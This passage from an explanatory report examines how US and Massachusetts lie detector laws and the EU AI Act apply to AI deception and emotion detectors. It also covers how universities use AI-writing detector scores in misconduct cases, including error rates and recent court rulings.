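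Detectors that analyze text are harder to classify. The Labor Department's regulations exclude written honesty tests from the definition of a lie detector, even when a machine scores them. An employer might argue that this exclusion also covers running a worker's written account through a text detector. But the usual honesty test is a questionnaire about attitudes to stealing, whereas the detector would assess whether a particular account is a lie, as a polygraph examiner does.

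Massachusetts has a broader law. It covers any "device, mechanism, instrument or written examination" used for "purporting to assist in" detecting deception or judging honesty, according to the definition quoted in the 2024 ruling *Baker v. CVS Health Corporation* (FindLaw). Because of the word "purporting", a tool that can't detect lies still counts if an employer uses it as though it could. Employers must also print a notice on job applications that lie detector tests are unlawful. *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (Jones Day, 2024) reports that nobody tried to enforce that requirement for nearly 40 years, until lawyers began filing class actions in 2023.

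One of the first plaintiffs was Brendan Baker, who had applied for a job at the pharmacy chain CVS. He recorded answers to questions such as "What does integrity mean to you?" on a video platform made by HireVue. According to his complaint, software analysed his expressions, eye contact and voice, and gave CVS a score. HireVue had advertised that it could help with "lie detection". Baker said he didn't know he was taking a lie detector test. The judge allowed his claim over the missing notice to go ahead, but CVS settled in 2024, so no court decided whether the interview was a lie detector test.

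Later judges have focused on the tool's purpose. In October 2025 a federal judge dismissed a similar claim against the bank JPMorgan Chase because the applicant had shown only that HireVue's interviews could serve as lie detector tests, not that the bank used them that way. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, reports in *When Is AI Use in Massachusetts Illegal* that the judge sent the claim about the missing notice to a state court. Cullen (2026) reported in *1st Circ. Skeptical That JPMorgan AI Tool Broke Mass. Law* that in July the appeal judges also sounded doubtful about the claim.

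In February 2026, a Massachusetts judge ruled that Amazon's hiring assessment could plausibly be a lie detector test, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Unable to Slip Job-Seeker’s Lie Detector AI Claims* (2026). The assessment hardly resembled a polygraph, since it required applicants to rate statements about matters such as planning and persistence. But Amazon also told them that it could detect "suspicious" responses, including attempts to fabricate, and that these could affect future applications. The Employer Handbook's *Is Your Hiring Assessment a Lie Detector in Disguise* notes that the ruling let the case continue without deciding who was right. Two weeks earlier, another Massachusetts judge had dismissed a case against AT&T, rejecting the argument that telling applicants to answer honestly turns an assessment into a lie detector test, as Manganis (2026) reported in *AT&T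 Wins Toss Of Job-Seeker's 'Lie Detector' Claims*.

Software sold to catch liars would be difficult to defend under any of these rulings. But because the rulings focus on purpose, vendors can easily avoid them by describing their software differently. Fisher Phillips advises employers to avoid suppliers that promise "deception detection" or "honesty scoring", and to ask their existing suppliers to change such language. A vendor could rename its deception score "communication quality" without altering the software, and a rejected applicant would then struggle to prove what the score was for.

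Neither law helps students much, because both protect employees and job applicants. An American university that used a lie detector on a student's denial would have to consider its own disciplinary code and, if it is public, the Constitution. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court held that before even a short suspension, a public school must tell a student what he is accused of and, if he denies it, explain the evidence and hear his side.

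### The European ban on inferring emotions

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break the Act's bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover (Pingen, 2025).

Lying isn't an emotion, so a vendor could argue that the ban doesn't cover lie detectors. The Act defines an "emotion recognition system" to include software that infers "emotions or intentions", but the ban mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* finds it unclear whether the ban extends to intentions, though it notes that the Dutch data protection authority thinks it does.

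*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* suggests that the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work and in education covers lie detectors. The guidelines give lie detectors as an example of emotion recognition in law enforcement, and interpret "emotions or intentions" broadly. They also allow a university to track a student's eyes during an online exam to see whether she is looking at notes, but not to infer that she is anxious. Many lie detectors rely on signs of anxiety or arousal. On the Commission's reading, an employer or university that used one to analyse someone's face, voice or eyes would probably be breaking the law. The guidelines don't bind the EU's Court of Justice, which could read the ban more narrowly.

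The safety exception wouldn't cover an employer investigating a theft, because the guidelines limit it to protecting life and health and specifically exclude theft and fraud. In the United States, a theft is grounds for a private employer to request a polygraph. A traditional polygraph scored by hand falls outside the AI Act, though national laws may forbid it. European and American law are therefore both more permissive toward traditional polygraphs than toward AI lie detectors.

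The ban has a large gap. It applies only to inferences from biometric data, meaning data about someone's body or behaviour, such as their voice or typing rhythm, and the Commission gives analysis of written text as an example of what falls outside it. An employer could therefore run a worker's written explanation through a text lie detector without breaching the ban, although data-protection law would still apply. This gap is hard to justify on the Act's own reasoning, because its preamble cites unreliable software and the power that employers and schools hold over people, and both concerns apply just as much to a written denial.

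### AI-writing detectors

Universities' experience with AI-writing detectors is the best available guide to how panels might treat a deception score. These tools estimate whether a language model wrote a text, not whether a student lied. But they raise the same problem, because a panel has to weigh a score from software it can't question against a student's denial.

Many of these detectors measure perplexity, or how hard it is for a language model to predict each next word. Machine text tends to be predictable, but so is writing by people with a limited vocabulary. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran seven detectors on 91 essays written by non-native speakers for an English exam. On average the detectors flagged 61% of them as AI-written, while they were nearly always right about essays by American schoolchildren. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary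 of the exam essays, the false positive rate fell to about 12%. The sample was small and the detectors were early ones, so the figures are a poor guide to current products, but the bias comes from measuring perplexity.

Vendors of AI-writing detectors have been fairly open about their limits. When OpenAI released a detector in January 2023, it warned against using it as the primary tool for any decision. The detector caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. A flag was therefore 2.9 times as likely for AI text as for human text, a better ratio than the text lie detector's 1.7. OpenAI still withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, has said its false positive rate is below 1% for documents in which it finds more than 20% AI writing. It also tells universities not to use the result as the sole basis for action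 against a student.

Even 1% can mean many students. The table takes Turnitin's limit as the actual rate, assumes that the detector catches 85% of AI-written essays, and applies it to 10,000 essays:

| | AI-written essays flagged | Honest essays flagged | Honest share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 essays written by AI | 850 | 90 | 10% |
| 100 essays written by AI | 85 | 99 | 54% |

If a tenth of 10,000 students cheated, a 1% false positive rate would lead to accusations against 90 honest ones. If only one in a hundred cheated, most of the accused would be honest. Vanderbilt University made a similar calculation in 2023 before switching off Turnitin's AI detector. It had put 75,000 papers through Turnitin the year before, so a 1% error rate could have meant about 750 false flags. The text lie detector has a false positive rate of 47%, so it would flag about 4,200 of the 9,000 honest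 students in the first example.

The risk also grows with each essay. A student who submits 30 essays during a degree would have a 26% chance of at least one false flag if errors fell at random. The errors probably aren't random, because the software will tend to repeatedly flag someone whose natural style looks like machine text. A panel could easily mistake three flags in three years for a pattern of cheating.

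AI-writing detectors are easier to test than lie detectors because developers can run them on thousands of essays written before ChatGPT existed, which are certain to be human-written. Nobody has a comparable collection of denials known to be true. Even a correct flag doesn't prove misconduct, since the student may have used a translation or grammar tool that the course allowed.

### How scores became verdicts

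The Australian Catholic University's misconduct procedure gave too much weight to AI-detector scores. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported in October 2025 that the university had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. Staff asked accused students for evidence that they had done the work, such as handwritten notes and internet search histories. The university dismissed about a quarter of the referrals after investigating. It stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025.

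A flag started the case, and the student then had to disprove it. An honest student who threw away her notes is in the same position as a suspect without an alibi. Her missing notes count against her, and no one has to show that the score was right.

Outside reviewers have begun to object to how universities use AI detectors. In July 2025 the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which handles student complaints in England and Wales, published summaries of cases in which it had upheld complaints about universities' reliance on Turnitin's detector. It holds that the burden of proving misconduct is on the university. In early 2026 a New York judge overturned Adelphi University's finding that a first-year student, Orion Newby, had used AI in an essay that Turnitin had flagged, and ordered the university to clear his record.

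A detector's flag should be a lead to investigate, as it was in a case at Hingham High School in Massachusetts. In December 2023 the school caught a student using AI in a history project and punished him. Turnitin had flagged the work, but the teacher then checked the document's revision history, which showed that the student had spent about 52 minutes on the project, while most of his classmates had spent between seven and nine hours. The project also cited books that don't exist. This evidence would have been enough to support the case against him without the detector. His parents sued in 2024, and that November a federal judge refused to order the school to change his grade.

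### Procedures that keep a score supplementary

Notice has to come early enough to be useful. The polygraph law gives a worker two days' notice of the test and the reason for it. Baker said he did not know that software was assessing his honesty. HR Dive, a trade publication, reports that he also alleged he could neither opt out nor challenge the results. A person who doesn't know that a score exists cannot correct it, so whoever reads the score won't hear that person's account.

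Access to the result should include the score, what the software analysed and its error rate. A student who receives only "74% AI" can do little except deny it. If the university also shows her which passages triggered the flag, she can explain, for example, that she copied the definitions from the course handbook.

The accused person needs a chance to explain before anyone reaches a view, and the explanation must be able to change the outcome. Offering a lighter penalty for admitting the offence undermines this, because an innocent student who fears expulsion may accept a warning instead. The university will then record the flag as correct. The Hingham teacher took a better approach, looking for evidence that would be different if the student were honest. A university can compare drafts, or ask the student to discuss her argument in person.

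If a panel has only a flag and a denial, any finding of guilt rests on the flag alone, whatever the policy calls it, and the panel should drop the case. Under this rule, universities would have to drop some true cases, since a careful cheat leaves no revision history. Employers would have to drop more, because an essay usually has drafts to check, while a warehouse worker who says only "I didn't take it" has given his employer nothing to check. Panels will therefore be most tempted to rely on a deception score in the cases where nothing can corroborate it.
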